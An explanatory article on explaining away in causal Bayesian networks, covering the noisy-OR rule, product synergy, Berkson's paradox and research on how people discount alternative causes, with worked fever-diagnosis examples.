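# Explaining away in causal Bayesian networks and how people reason about it

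## What is explaining away?

Explaining away is a pattern of reasoning about causes. When two causes can each produce the same effect and the effect has occurred, learning that one cause was present usually makes the other less likely. Computer scientists and statisticians derive this pattern from probability theory. Psychologists have studied for about half a century whether people's reasoning follows it, and how closely.

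Suppose that a virus (A) and a bacterium (B) can each cause a fever (E), and that each infects one patient in ten. When the doctor learns that a patient has a fever, the probability of the virus rises from .10 to .35. If a test then finds the bacterium, the probability of the virus falls to .12, and if the test rules the bacterium out, it rises to .48. Either result substantially changes the probability of the virus, even though nobody has tested for it.

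We can get these numbers by counting cases among 10,000 hypothetical patients. The virus infects 1,000 of them, and the bacterium infects 1,000. The two infections are independent, so a tenth of the patients with the virus also have the bacterium. That makes 100 patients with both, 900 with only the virus, 900 with only the bacterium and 8,100 with neither.

In this example, 10% of patients have a fever for reasons other than the two infections, so 810 of the 8,100 uninfected patients have one. Of 100 patients with only the virus, 10 would have a fever anyway. The virus causes a fever in 80% of the people it infects, so it gives one to 72 of the other 90, for a total of 82. The total is the same for 100 patients with only the bacterium. Of 100 patients with both infections, 82 have a fever from the virus or the other causes, and the bacterium causes one in 80% of the remaining 18, for a total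 of just over 96.

| Infection | Patients | Patients with a fever |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 100 | 96 |
| Virus only | 900 | 738 |
| Bacterium only | 900 | 738 |
| Neither | 8,100 | 810 |
| Total | 10,000 | 2,382 |

Of the 2,382 patients with a fever, 834 (35%) have the virus. If the test finds the bacterium, the doctor's patient must be one of the 834 with both a fever and the bacterium, of whom only 96 (12%) have the virus. If the test finds no bacterium, the patient must be one of the other 1,548 with a fever, of whom 738 (48%) have the virus.

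Each of these percentages is a conditional probability, which is the share of a given group that has some feature. In the usual notation, the feature goes before the bar and the conditions that define the group go after it. P(A|E) is the probability that a patient with a fever has the virus, and P(A|E,B) is the probability that a patient with a fever and the bacterium has the virus.

### The network behind the numbers

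The fever example is a small causal Bayesian network, which is a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects, together with a probability for each variable given its direct causes. Here the graph is A → E ← B. The fever, E, is a collider because two arrows run into it, and the whole graph is called a collider or common-effect structure.

A cause's prior, or base rate, is its probability before anything is known about the effect or the other cause. *Explaining away* (Liefgreen, Tešić and Lagnado, 2018) sets out the six numbers needed to complete a network of this shape: the two priors, and the four probabilities of the effect with both causes, with each cause alone and with neither. Every other probability in the example follows from these six.

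The four fever probabilities (.96, .82, .82 and .10) were calculated from three numbers. One is the leak, the probability that the effect occurs when none of the listed causes is present. It is .1 here and accounts for any causes the graph leaves out. The other two are the causal powers of the virus and the bacterium, both .8. Causal power is the probability that a cause, when present, produces the effect by itself.

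Causal power is easy to confuse with observed rates. Among patients with the virus alone, 82% have a fever, but the leak causes some of those fevers. The virus raises the fever rate by .82 minus .10, or .72, but this understates its power, because 10 in every 100 patients would have had a fever without it. The distinction matters in psychology largely because of Cheng's *From Covariation to Causation* (1997), which argued that people treat the rates they observe as signs of a power they cannot observe. Cheng illustrates this with her own allergy test. A doctor scratched her skin in a grid and put a different food on each scratch, and hives came up at every spot. The scratches alone gave her hives. The foods made no difference to the rate, but the doctor could not conclude that they were harmless, because every spot would have had hives without them.

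The rule that combined the powers and the leak is called the noisy-OR. It is an "or" because any one of the causes can be enough to produce the effect, and it is "noisy" because any of them can fail to. The effect is absent only if every cause that is present fails and the leak fails too. When a patient has both infections, the chance of failure is .2 for each infection and .9 for the leak. The product is .036, so about 4 in 100 such patients have no fever.

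The noisy-OR rule saves a lot of work when an effect has many possible causes. *Practical Issues in Constructing a Bayes' Belief Network* (Henrion, 2013), a 1980s paper later put online, describes building a network from a plant pathologist's knowledge of diseased apple trees. One variable was growth late in the season, which makes a tree vulnerable to cold. The expert put its probability at .1 with no special cause, .6 after a warm fall, .8 after late pruning and .9 after both. Using only the first three numbers, the noisy-OR gives .91 for a tree with both causes. With a third cause in the model, the expert had to supply eight probabilities, while the rule would have needed four.

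The example makes two separate assumptions of independence. The first is that people with the virus are no more or less likely than others to have the bacterium. The second is that the virus has the same power to produce a fever whether or not the bacterium is present. Either can be false. Cruz, Hahn and colleagues (2020) point out in *Explaining Away, Augmentation, and the Assumption of Independence* that causes sometimes strengthen or weaken each other's contribution, and that researchers who use the noisy-OR by default may be describing a situation that their participants do not have in mind.

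### Why unrelated causes become related

In the full population, having the bacterium doesn't change a person's chance of having the virus. The virus infects 10% of the people with the bacterium and 10% of the people without it, so a doctor who didn't know whether a patient had a fever would learn nothing about one infection from the other.

The link appears when the doctor looks only at patients with a fever. Fever occurs in 96 in 100 patients with both infections, 82 in 100 of those with one, and only 10 in 100 of those with neither. Among people without the bacterium, nine in ten have no infection, and most of those have no fever. Leaving out people without a fever therefore raises the share with the virus from 10% to 48%. Among people with the bacterium, most have a fever whether or not they have the virus, so the share with the virus stays close to 10%. This means a fever is good evidence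 of the virus only when nothing else accounts for it.

Neither infection affects the other. The dependence comes from which patients are under consideration. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen, 2026) gives an example from outside medicine. Suppose academic ability and parental wealth are unrelated in the population, and a university admits students either for their ability or for their parents' donations. Among its students, wealth and ability occur together less often than they would by chance, so learning that a student has rich parents is a reason to lower one's estimate of that student's ability. Statisticians call this collider bias or, when it comes from selection as it does here, Berkson's paradox. Explaining away is a special case of collider bias.

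Learning the value of the middle variable creates a dependence between the outer two in a collider, but removes it in a common-cause structure, where one cause has two effects. Suppose that the virus causes both a fever and a cough, each with power .8 and a leak of .1, and that the bacterium plays no role. About 17% of all patients have a fever, compared with 44% of patients with a cough, because a cough is a sign of the virus and the virus also causes fever. Once a test has confirmed the virus, the cough provides no further information about fever, since 82% of virus patients have a fever whether they cough or not.

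Pearl (1986), in *Fusion, Propagation, and Structuring in Belief Networks*, turned this contrast into a general rule for reading graphs. Suppose two variables are connected only through a third. If the third is their common cause, or a link in a chain from one to the other, the two are independent once it is known. If it is their common effect, they are independent beforehand but may become dependent once it is known. Evidence from further downstream, such as a nurse's note that the patient was shivering, can also make the causes dependent, even if no one observes the common effect itself.

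### The strict definition

Explaining away, in the sense that most recent experiments use, is an ordering of three probabilities:

P(A|E,B) < P(A|E) < P(A|E, not B)

When the fever is present, belief in the virus is lowest if the bacterium is known to be present (.12), higher if its presence is unknown (.35), and highest if it is known to be absent (.48). Rottman and Hastie (2015), in *Do Markov Violations and Failures of Explaining Away Persist with Experience?*, give the same ordering for a patient with a cough that either flu or asthma could have caused. Flu is less likely if the patient has a history of asthma than if the history is unknown, and more likely if the patient has no such history. Cruz and colleagues call the increase in belief when the other cause is ruled out "augmentation", a term with a longer and more complicated history in psychology.

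Explaining away is measured against P(A|E), the probability of the virus once the fever is known, rather than against the prior. Finding the bacterium lowers the probability of the virus to .12, still slightly above the prior of .10. The bacterium sometimes fails to produce a fever, so a fever in someone who has it is still weak evidence that another cause was also present. The probability of the virus would fall all the way back to .10 only if the bacterium always produced a fever.

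The middle term also has to lie between the other two, or equal both, because it is their weighted average. The weights are the shares of feverish patients who do and do not have the bacterium (35% and 65% here). So if a person's probabilities are coherent, each half of the ordering implies the other. People who estimate the three numbers one at a time can violate this. Someone might lower their belief in the virus on learning that the patient has the bacterium, but leave it unchanged on learning that the patient does not. An experiment that asks for only two of the three judgments could miss this.

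A common-effect graph does not guarantee explaining away. For some pairs of causes, once the effect is known to have occurred, learning that one cause is present makes the other more likely. In *Explaining 'explaining away'*, Wellman and Henrion (1993) identified product synergy as the property of the causes' interaction that determines whether the other cause's probability rises or falls.

### Where the idea came from

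The idea has two origins, which for some time had little to do with each other. The older is attribution theory, the study in social psychology of how ordinary people explain behaviour and events. *When One Model Casts Doubt on Another* (Khemlani and Oppenheimer, 2010) traces the first observation of the phenomenon to Edward Jones and Keith Davis in 1965 and credits the original description to Harold Kelley in 1972. Kelley proposed that people have rough schemas of how causes combine. In one schema, each of several causes could have produced the event alone, and people give a cause less of a role to the degree that other causes are present (summarised in Rosenfield and Stephan, 1977, *When discounting fails*). Kelley called this the discounting principle and paired it with an augmenting principle for causes that work against the effect. His verbal account gave the direction of the change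 in belief but no way to calculate its size.

The other origin is artificial intelligence. In 1983, Kim and Pearl's *A Computational Model for Causal and Diagnostic Reasoning in Inference Systems* described a Mr. Holmes, whose neighbour phones to say she can hear a burglar alarm from the direction of his house. Before rushing home, he remembers that an earthquake set the alarm off last time. On the drive he hears a radio report of an earthquake, and a burglary now seems less likely because the earthquake "explains away" the alarm.

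Existing methods handled this badly because they arranged variables in trees, where each variable could have only one direct cause. A programmer had to lump burglary and earthquake together as states of a single variable. Kim and Pearl worked out how to update beliefs efficiently when an effect has several separate causes. In their scheme, news of an earthquake does not change the probability of a burglary until there is some evidence of an alarm, such as the neighbour's call.

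Pearl's fuller treatment in 1986 presented belief networks partly as a proposal about how human knowledge is organised. He began from attempts to build a computational model of human inference, and he argued that people readily judge whether one thing depends on another even when they are reluctant to give a numerical estimate. According to Ambuehl and colleagues, psychologists took up the networks in earnest around the turn of the millennium. Unlike Kelley's principles, the networks gave psychologists an exact figure, for any given set of priors, powers and leak, with which to compare a person's answer.

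## Under what conditions should one cause make another less likely?

Explaining away depends on whether the causes are related before anyone learns about the effect, and on how they combine to produce it. For variables that are either present or absent, one formula covers both factors and shows when learning that one cause is present should lower belief in the other, raise it, or leave it unchanged.

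### The general condition

The formula is easiest to write in terms of odds, which are the number of cases with a feature divided by the number without it. In the fever example, 96 of the feverish patients with the bacterium also have the virus and 738 do not, so their odds of having the virus are 96 to 738, or .13. Among feverish patients without the bacterium, 738 have the virus and 810 do not, so their odds are .91. The odds ratio is .13 divided by .91, or .14.

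Among feverish patients, an odds ratio below 1 means the virus is less common in those with the bacterium than in those without it. P(A|E) always lies between the probabilities of the virus in these two groups, so an odds ratio below 1 is equivalent to explaining away in the strict sense.

To derive the odds ratio, we can divide the patients into four groups: those with both infections, only the virus, only the bacterium, and neither. A group's share of the feverish patients is its share of all patients, multiplied by its own fever rate and divided by the overall fever rate. When we write out the odds ratio using these shares, the overall fever rate appears twice above the line and twice below it, and cancels. That leaves

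OR(A,B given E) = OR(A,B) × [P(E|A,B) · P(E|neither)] / [P(E|A only) · P(E|B only)]

OR(A,B), the prior odds ratio, describes how the causes are related in the whole population. It is 1 if the causes are independent. The fraction after it, the interaction factor, depends only on how often the effect occurs in each of the four groups. For the fever it is (.964 × .10) / (.82 × .82), or .14. Because the two infections are independent, .14 is also the odds ratio among feverish patients.

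When the causes are independent, the interaction factor determines whether learning that one cause was present makes the other more or less likely. The other cause becomes less likely if the factor is below 1 and more likely if it is above 1, and its probability doesn't change if the factor is exactly 1. The priors are not part of the factor and affect only how far belief should move.

Epidemiologists have long used this result to study biased samples, and Jiang and Ding (2016) prove it in a few lines in *The Directions of Selection Bias*. In artificial intelligence, Henrion and Druzdzel (1990) noted in *Qualitative propagation and scenario-based approaches to explanation of probabilistic reasoning* that explaining away had often been discussed informally, but without a precise account of when it applies. They proved that, for independent yes-or-no causes, comparing the two products in the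 interaction factor gives a necessary and sufficient condition for explaining away.

Wellman and Henrion developed this comparison into a general theory of product synergy. Synergy is negative when P(E|A,B) · P(E|neither) is smaller than P(E|A only) · P(E|B only), positive when it is larger, and zero when the two are equal. They also thought it justified Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations. If the possible causes of a symptom have negative product synergy, confirming one of them reduces the need for the others, so a diagnostic program can skip many combinations of diseases.

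The interaction factor can be understood more intuitively as a comparison of how strongly a fever indicates the virus in patients with and without the bacterium. A fever is evidence of the virus because fevers are more common with the virus than without it. In patients without the bacterium, the virus makes a fever 8.2 times as likely (.82 against .10). In patients with the bacterium, it makes a fever only 1.18 times as likely (.964 against .82). Dividing 1.18 by 8.2 gives .14 again. So independent causes explain each other away when the effect is weaker evidence for either one in the presence of the other.

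The graph alone doesn't determine whether one cause makes another less likely, although psychologists sometimes write as if it did. In *Discounting and Augmentation in Causal Conditional Reasoning*, Hall, Ali and colleagues (2016) consider a blown fuse and a power cut, either of which could put out the lights. They state that their predictions rely only on the pattern of independence in the graph. But they also need a rule for combining causes to conclude that, if the lights are out, a power cut makes a blown fuse less likely rather than more likely. They do attach such a rule, the noisy-OR, to their graph.

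### How the causes combine

Under the noisy-OR, the interaction factor is below 1 in every case of practical interest. Let f be the probability that the leak fails to produce the effect, and let r and s be the probabilities that A and B fail to produce it when they are present. Since the effect is absent only if everything fails, its probability is 1 − f with neither cause, 1 − fr with A only, 1 − fs with B only and 1 − frs with both. Multiplying out and subtracting gives

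(1 − frs)(1 − f) − (1 − fr)(1 − fs) = −f(1 − r)(1 − s)

The causal powers are 1 − r and 1 − s, and f is one minus the leak. The difference between the two products is therefore −(1 − leak) × (power of A) × (power of B). Druzdzel and Henrion (1993) derive the same expression in *Intercausal Reasoning with Uninstantiated Ancestor Nodes*. In the fever example, the difference is −.9 × .8 × .8, or −.576. It can never be positive, and it is zero only if one of the powers is 0, so that "cause" never produces the effect, or if the leak is 1, so the effect always occurs anyway.

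The leak matters because it is another possible explanation for the effect. Nguyen, Dafoe and Ogburn (2016), in *The Magnitude and Direction of Collider Bias for Binary Variables*, describe a party of 100 people, half of whom ate tainted food. Ten have the flu, five in each half. Suppose that the food and the flu always cause a fever, and that nothing else does. Then all the feverish guests who avoided the food have the flu, compared with 10% of those who ate it, and the interaction factor is 0. Now suppose that a fifth of the guests who neither ate the food nor have the flu also develop a fever. The feverish guests who avoided the food then include nine without the flu as well as the five with it, so only 36% of them have the flu, and the interaction factor rises to .2.

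Additive causes explain each other away too. Suppose that 10% of people with neither cause have the effect, and that each cause adds .40 to its probability, making it .50 with one cause and .90 with both. The interaction factor is (.90 × .10) / (.50 × .50), or .36. In general, the numerator minus the denominator is the negative of the two added amounts multiplied together, so the factor is below 1 whenever both causes raise the probability of the effect, whatever the leak.

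If two independent causes each multiply the effect's probability, then once the effect has occurred, learning that one cause is present does not change the probability of the other. For example, if each cause triples a probability of .10, the effect occurs in 30% of cases with one cause and 90% of cases with both. The probabilities with both causes and with neither multiply to .90 × .10 = .09, and the two single-cause probabilities multiply to .30 × .30 = .09, so the interaction factor is 1. Causes combine this way when an effect requires two separate steps and each cause helps with a different one. Suppose a referral triples an applicant's chance of getting an interview, and coaching triples the chance of passing it. An employer who learns that a new recruit had a referral has no reason to change her estimate of whether he also had coaching.

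When causes are conjunctive, finding one makes the other more likely once the effect has been observed. Suppose that the virus and the bacterium have no effect separately but together raise the fever rate from .10 to .82. Of 10,000 patients, 100 have both infections, and 82 of them have a fever. Fever also occurs in 90 of the 900 patients with only the virus, 90 of the 900 with only the bacterium and 810 of the 8,100 with neither. A fever raises the probability of the virus from .10 to only .16, since most fevers have nothing to do with either infection. If a test then finds the bacterium, the probability of the virus rises to .48, because patients with the bacterium are far more likely to have a fever if they also have the virus. If the test finds no bacterium, the virus could not have contributed to the fever, and its probability returns to .10.

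Henrion and Druzdzel give the example of flammable material and a source of ignition, which together can start a fire. Someone who sees smoke and then finds flammable material has more reason to suspect that a source of ignition was present too. This reversal of explaining away depends on the smoke having other possible causes. If only the combination could produce smoke, the smoke would already prove that both were present, and finding one would not make the other more likely.

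The table compares the four rules, with a prior of .10 for each cause.

| How the causes combine | P(E) with neither, one and both | Interaction factor | Belief in A once E has occurred | If B is present | If B is absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy-OR | .10, .82, .96 | .14 | .35 | .12 | .48 |
| Additive | .10, .50, .90 | .36 | .30 | .17 | .36 |
| Multiplicative | .10, .30, .90 | 1 | .25 | .25 | .25 |
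| Conjunctive | .10, .10, .82 | 8.2 | .16 | .48 | .10 |

Real causes may fall between these rules, for instance when each can produce the effect alone but they also reinforce each other. Reinforcement reverses the inference only if the probability of the effect with both causes exceeds P(E|A only) × P(E|B only) / P(E|neither). In the fever example this threshold is 6.7, and no probability can exceed 1. Two strong causes with a small leak will therefore explain each other away however much they reinforce each other.

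When causes are weak, a moderate amount of reinforcement would be enough for a reversal. If the effect occurs in 10% of cases with neither cause and 20% with either one alone, the threshold is 40%, and the noisy-OR gives 29% for both causes together. Nguyen and colleagues map where explaining away and its reversal occur for all possible combinations of the four probabilities, and find that the region of reversal shrinks as the probability of the effect with neither cause approaches zero.

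A simpler test is whether the two causes together raise the probability of the effect by more than the sum of what they add separately. Researchers in AI call this property additive synergy, and it gives the wrong answer in some cases. Suppose the effect has a probability of .35 when both of the same weak causes are present. Together they add .25 to its probability, while each adds only .10 alone, so they have positive additive synergy. But .35 is below the threshold of .40, so learning that one cause was present still makes the other less likely.

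The same formula applies to inhibitory causes. Suppose that a drug prevents half of all fevers, whatever their source, and that people take it regardless of whether they have the virus. The fever rate is .10 with neither drug nor virus, .82 with only the virus, .05 with only the drug and .41 with both. The product of the first and last rates equals the product of the middle two (.041), so learning that a feverish patient took the drug doesn't change the probability that the patient has the virus. If the drug were less effective against fevers caused by the virus than against other fevers, the interaction factor would be above 1, and a fever would be stronger evidence of the virus in someone who had taken the drug than in someone who hadn't.

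An unobserved third cause can reverse the inference. Druzdzel and Henrion construct a case in which A and B have negative product synergy whether a third cause, X, is present or absent. With X present, the effect's probability is .99 with both A and B, .80 with only one of them and .60 with neither. With X absent, the probabilities are .99, .20 and 0. If X has a probability of .5 and its state is unknown, the averages are .99, .50 and .30. Because .99 × .30 (.297) is greater than .50 × .50 (.25), learning that A is present then makes B more likely once the effect has been observed.

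This happens because ruling out B makes X a more likely source of the effect, and X makes A less necessary. The problem does not arise under the noisy-OR, where an unobserved, independent third cause becomes part of the leak and A and B continue to explain each other away.

### Causes that are already related

So far the causes have been independent, with a prior odds ratio of 1, but often they are not. For example, two infections may both spread in crowded housing, so people who have one are more likely to have the other. The presence of one cause is then direct evidence for the other, which works against explaining away.

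According to the formula, the two influences cancel when the prior odds ratio is 1 divided by the interaction factor. The fever's interaction factor is .14, so the prior odds ratio would have to be about 7. Suppose that the virus and the bacterium still infect 1,000 patients each, but that about 350 patients have both infections instead of 100. Among all patients, 35% of those with the bacterium have the virus, compared with 7% of the others. Among feverish patients, 39% have the virus whether or not they have the bacterium. A doctor who knew this would be right not to change her mind about whether a feverish patient has the virus after seeing the result of a test for the bacterium.

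If the prior odds ratio were above 7, finding the bacterium would make the virus more likely even in a feverish patient. Cruz and colleagues describe an extreme case in which two causes are very rare but almost always occur together. Learning that one was present is then such strong evidence for the other that it can outweigh explaining away.

A negative relation between two causes can also make one less likely when the other is confirmed. If the causes can never occur together, confirming one rules out the other, however they combine to produce the effect. This holds even if the effect has not occurred, so it is a different inference from explaining away, which depends on knowing that the effect occurred.

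A relation between the causes in the population changes the prior odds ratio, while causes that strengthen each other's influence on the effect change the interaction factor. Either can weaken or reverse explaining away. When the causes are related, though, multiplying by the interaction factor works only for odds ratios. Gkatzionis, Seaman and colleagues (2025) show in *Relationship between collider bias and interactions on the log-additive scale* that the ratio of two probabilities can differ between the whole population and cases with the effect, even when the interaction factor is 1.

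### When the effect is absent or uncertain

The same formula works for an effect known to be absent if we replace each probability of the effect with the probability that it fails to occur. Under the noisy-OR, those probabilities are f with neither cause, fr with A alone, fs with B alone and frs with both. The two products, frs × f and fr × fs, are then equal, so the interaction factor is exactly 1.

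In the fever example, learning that the patient has no fever lowers the probability of the virus from .10 to .02, and it stays at .02 whatever the result of the bacterium test. A normal temperature means that any infection present failed to cause a fever. Under the noisy-OR, one infection's failure to cause a fever is independent of the other's, so there is no explaining away when the fever is absent.

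Agosta (1991), in *"Conditional Inter-Causally Independent" Node Distributions, a Property of "Noisy-Or" Models*, illustrates this with paw prints in a house. If there are prints, learning that the household owns a Persian makes it less likely to own a tabby too. If a search finds no prints, we may doubt that the household owns either cat, but learning whether it owns one does not change our belief about the other.

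Agosta also shows that two genuine causes cannot stay independent both when the effect is present and when it is absent. Independence in both states would require P(E|A,B) and P(E|neither) to have the same product and the same sum as P(E|A only) and P(E|B only). Two pairs of numbers with the same sum and product are the same pair, so P(E|neither) would have to equal either P(E|A only) or P(E|B only). One of the causes would then make no difference to the effect.

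This means that multiplicative causes, which remain independent when the effect occurs, must become dependent when it doesn't. Conjunctive causes also become dependent when the effect is absent. In the conjunctive version of the fever example, a patient without a fever has a .09 probability of having the virus. Finding the bacterium lowers this to .02, because the two infections together would probably have caused a fever. Under the noisy-OR, finding it would make no difference. Judgments about cases where the effect is absent are therefore a good way to detect that someone is using a rule other than the noisy-OR.

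People often have only indirect evidence about the effect. Suppose 60% of patients with a fever and 10% of patients without one shiver, and the doctor hears only that a patient was shivering. In the original noisy-OR example, the probability of the virus is then .24. It falls to .11 if a test finds the bacterium and rises to .27 if the test rules it out. These probabilities are in the same order as for a confirmed fever, but the gap between the probabilities after the two test results shrinks from .36 to .16.

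If the patient was not shivering, finding the bacterium instead raises the probability of the virus, from .06 to .09. The absence of shivering was evidence against a fever and therefore against the virus. But the bacterium makes a fever likely anyway, so the doctor should give the absence of shivering less weight, and the probability of the virus rises part of the way back.

In a noisy-OR, indirect evidence for the effect always means that learning one cause was present makes the other less likely. Indirect evidence against the effect always makes the other cause more likely, unless the evidence is conclusive. When causes combine in other ways, the direction can also depend on how strong the evidence is. In the earlier example, two weak causes produce the effect in 20% of cases separately and 35% together, with a leak of 10%. If a symptom is between 1 and 11 times as common with the effect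 as without it, learning that one cause was present makes the other more likely, but above 11 times it makes the other less likely. Two doctors with the same model of the disease should therefore revise their estimates of the second cause in opposite directions if one has observed a symptom above this threshold and the other a symptom below it.

In larger networks, explaining away can pass from one effect to another. Henrion and Druzdzel describe Harry, who starts sneezing in a new acquaintance's house. He may be getting a cold, or a cat may have set off an allergy. Small paw prints on the furniture suggest a cat, which makes a cold less likely. Then he hears a small dog barking next door. The dog accounts for the paw prints, so a cat becomes less likely and a cold becomes more likely again. With the probabilities in their example, the chance of a cold is .52 after the sneeze, .27 after he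 sees the paw prints and about .45 after the bark.

### Causes and effects that come in amounts

Many causes are quantities, such as a dose or a temperature. Gkatzionis and colleagues extend the result to these while keeping the effect as something that either occurs or doesn't. They write the logarithm of the effect's probability as

log P(E|X,Y) = δ0 + δ1X + δ2Y + δ3XY

If δ3 is 0, the causes' influences on the probability of the effect multiply. For several common kinds of regression, the relation between X and Y is then the same among cases with the effect as in the population. If δ3 is negative, the relation among those cases shifts in the negative direction. For instance, when Y depends linearly on X with normally distributed errors, the slope changes by δ3 times the error variance.

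The effect can also be a quantity. Druzdzel and Henrion give the example of a farmer's crop, which depends on the fertiliser used in spring and the weather during the growing season. If the crop was extremely good, learning that the weather was extraordinarily good makes it less likely that the farmer used an efficient fertiliser.

A simple model shows the strength of the connection. Let the yield be the sum of three independent, normally distributed contributions, from fertiliser, weather and everything else. Once the yield is known, the covariance between fertiliser and weather changes from zero to

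−(variance of fertiliser × variance of weather) / variance of yield

If all three contributions have the same variance, the correlation between fertiliser and weather is −.5 once the harvest is known. In this model, the correlation is equally strong after a poor harvest and a good one. After a poor harvest, for example, learning that the weather was good makes it more likely that the fertiliser was bad. In a noisy-OR model, by contrast, the causes stay independent when the effect is absent.

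The causes also become dependent, once the yield is known, when their contributions multiply. If the yield were the fertiliser's contribution times the weather's, with nothing else involved, a larger contribution from one would require a smaller contribution from the other to produce the same yield. Similarly, a rectangle of known area must be narrower if it is longer.

### Berkson's paradox

Selection into a sample can be the common effect. If two characteristics both influence who is selected, the formula gives the relation between them among the people selected. Berkson's paradox arises when that relation differs from the one in the population. An epidemiologist who studies only hospital patients is conditioning on an effect, as is a doctor who considers only patients with a fever.

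The paradox is named after Berkson (1946), whose examples in *Limitations of the application of fourfold table analysis to hospital data* concern diabetes and cholecystitis, an inflammation of the gallbladder. Nguyen and colleagues reproduce a population of ten million in which 3% of people have cholecystitis, whether or not they have diabetes. In one hospital sample from this population, 4.9% of diabetics (28 of 576) have cholecystitis, compared with 3.3% of other patients (1,326 of 40,362), an odds ratio of 1.5.

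This positive relation is surprising, because people usually describe Berkson's paradox as a spurious negative relation, like the one between wealth and ability at the university that admits students for either. It arises from how often each group enters the sample. The rate per 100,000 is 406 for people with neither disease, 565 for those with only diabetes, 446 for those with only cholecystitis and 933 for those with both. If the two diseases had sent people to hospital independently, as in the noisy-OR, the rate for people with both would have been about 605, and the relation would have been very slightly negative. The relation becomes positive when that rate exceeds 620, a low threshold because neither disease alone raises the rate by much.

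Nguyen and colleagues adapt another of Berkson's samples, in which the diseases affect selection far more. About .5% of people with neither disease enter the sample, compared with 3% of those with only cholecystitis, 5.5% of those with only diabetes and 10.2% of those with both. The interaction factor is .31, and the two diseases now appear to protect against each other, even though the population is the same as before and only the selection has changed.

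If just one of the characteristics affects selection, the interaction factor is 1 and selection does not distort the odds ratio. Jiang and Ding use this to justify a standard rule for case-control studies, which compare people who have a disease with people who do not. Such studies typically recruit most of the available patients but only a small fraction of healthy people. This sampling does not distort the odds ratio as long as researchers choose the healthy people without regard to the exposure they are studying.

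Researchers can also use the formula to draw conclusions about the population from a sample. Jiang and Ding discuss a study of sudden infant death syndrome in which the odds ratio between a mother's reported use of antibiotics in pregnancy and her baby's death was 1.42. Suppose that both antibiotic use and the death made a family more likely to enter the study, and that the two did not reinforce each other's influence on selection. Then the interaction factor was at most 1, so the odds ratio in the population must be at least 1.42. Researchers could conclude this without knowing the exact rates of selection, but they would need to be right that the two did not reinforce each other.

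A common way to correct for selection is to give more weight to the kinds of people that the sample under-represents. Gkatzionis and colleagues warn that researchers often calculate these weights from a model with no interaction between the two characteristics. They argue that such weights will not adequately correct the bias, because the interaction determines its size.

The bias can also be too small to explain a puzzling finding. In 2025, *Collider Bias Is an Insufficient Explanation for the Inverse Obesity Paradox* reported simulations of research on body weight and prostate cancer. Even when an unmeasured factor had extremely strong effects, selection generally changed the odds ratio by no more than .04.

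## How large should the drop in belief be?

In the fever example, finding the bacterium lowers the probability of the virus from .35 to .12, a drop of 23 percentage points. The odds-ratio condition explains why the probability falls, but a smaller or larger drop would also satisfy it.

Psychologists argued for years about the size of the drop before anyone had worked out how large it should be. Khemlani and Oppenheimer list researchers who thought people discount too little, others who thought people discount too much, and one who thought they get it about right. In 1995 Michael Morris and Richard Larrick tried to clear this up by deriving from probability theory how much a person should discount, given their beliefs about the causes. They meant the result as a standard for judging people's answers, not a description of how people think.

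According to Khemlani and Oppenheimer, how much belief in a cause should drop depends on four quantities: the prior probability of each cause, its sufficiency, the correlation between the causes, and the number of causes that could have produced the effect. Sufficiency is the probability that the effect occurs when the cause is present. It is less than 1 for smoking and cancer because many smokers never get cancer. Changing the four quantities one at a time in the fever example shows how each affects the drop. Unless stated otherwise, the two infections remain independent, each with a prior of .10 and a power of .8, and the leak remains .1.

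### How common the causes are

Suppose each infection affects seven people in ten instead of one in ten. The probability of the virus is then .70 before the doctor knows anything about the patient and .78 after she learns of the fever. It falls to .73 if a test finds the bacterium and rises to .95 if the test rules it out. The drop is now only 5 points, although each infection is just as likely to cause a fever as before.

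| Prior of each infection | Virus, given a fever | Fever and bacterium | Fever, no bacterium | Drop | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| .01 | .07 | .01 | .08 | .06 | under .01 |
| .10 | .35 | .12 | .48 | .23 | .13 |
| .30 | .54 | .34 | .78 | .20 | .24 |
| .50 | .66 | .54 | .89 | .12 | .23 |
| .70 | .78 | .73 | .95 | .05 | .17 |
| .90 | .92 | .91 | .99 | .01 | .07 |

When the virus is very common, the doctor expects a patient to have it even without a fever. The fever raises that expectation only a little, so learning that the patient has the bacterium can lower it only a little. The drop is also small when both infections are very rare, because a fever is then weak evidence of the virus. With priors of .01, 86% of feverish patients have neither infection.

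Tešić (2020), in *Explanation and argument*, plots the drop and the rise for a simpler case, in which each cause always produces the effect and nothing else can. If both causes have the prior p, the probability of A once the effect has occurred is 1/(2 − p). It returns to p if B was present and goes to 1 if B was absent, so that

drop = (1 − p)² / (2 − p)

rise = (1 − p) / (2 − p)

The drop is close to .5 for very rare causes and shrinks as they become more common. It is .43 with priors of .1, .17 with priors of .5 and less than .01 with priors of .9. According to Tešić, lower priors typically produce more explaining away. The first row of the table is an exception because the fever example has a leak.

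The odds ratio is .14 in every row of the table, so the odds of the virus are always about one-seventh as high when the bacterium is found as when it is ruled out. A sevenfold change in odds shifts a probability a lot near the middle of the scale but only a little near 0 or 1. Participants in most experiments give probabilities, so their correct answers depend heavily on the priors.

### Small drops and large rises

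With rare infections, finding the bacterium changes the doctor's belief more than ruling it out does. With common ones it is the other way round. The reason lies in the weighted average behind the strict definition:

P(A|E) = P(B|E) · P(A|E,B) + P(not B|E) · P(A|E, not B)

The two weights add up to 1, so the left side can be split into P(B|E) · P(A|E) and P(not B|E) · P(A|E). Moving the terms for B to one side and the terms for its absence to the other gives

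P(B|E) · [P(A|E) − P(A|E,B)] = P(not B|E) · [P(A|E, not B) − P(A|E)]

The drop times the probability of finding B equals the rise times the probability of not finding it. With priors of .10, the drop is .235 and the rise is .127, and the products .235 × .35 and .127 × .65 are both about .082. With priors of .7, the bacterium is present in 78% of feverish patients. The drop is then .048 and the rise is .170, and the products .048 × .78 and .170 × .22 are both about .037.

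The drop is therefore larger than the rise when B is probably absent, and smaller when B is probably present. If a doctor is already fairly sure that a patient has the bacterium, a positive test for it should lower her belief in the virus only slightly, while a negative test should raise that belief by much more.

This derivation doesn't depend on causes or how they combine. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence* gives the general law that a person's belief before seeing some evidence must equal the average of the beliefs they might hold afterward, weighted by how likely each outcome is. His example of people breaking this law comes from the witch trials that the confessor Friedrich Spee observed. If an accused woman fled, her accusers took it as proof of guilt, and if she stayed, they concluded that the devil had detained her. Similarly, a doctor can't expect both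 possible results of the bacterium test to make the virus less likely.

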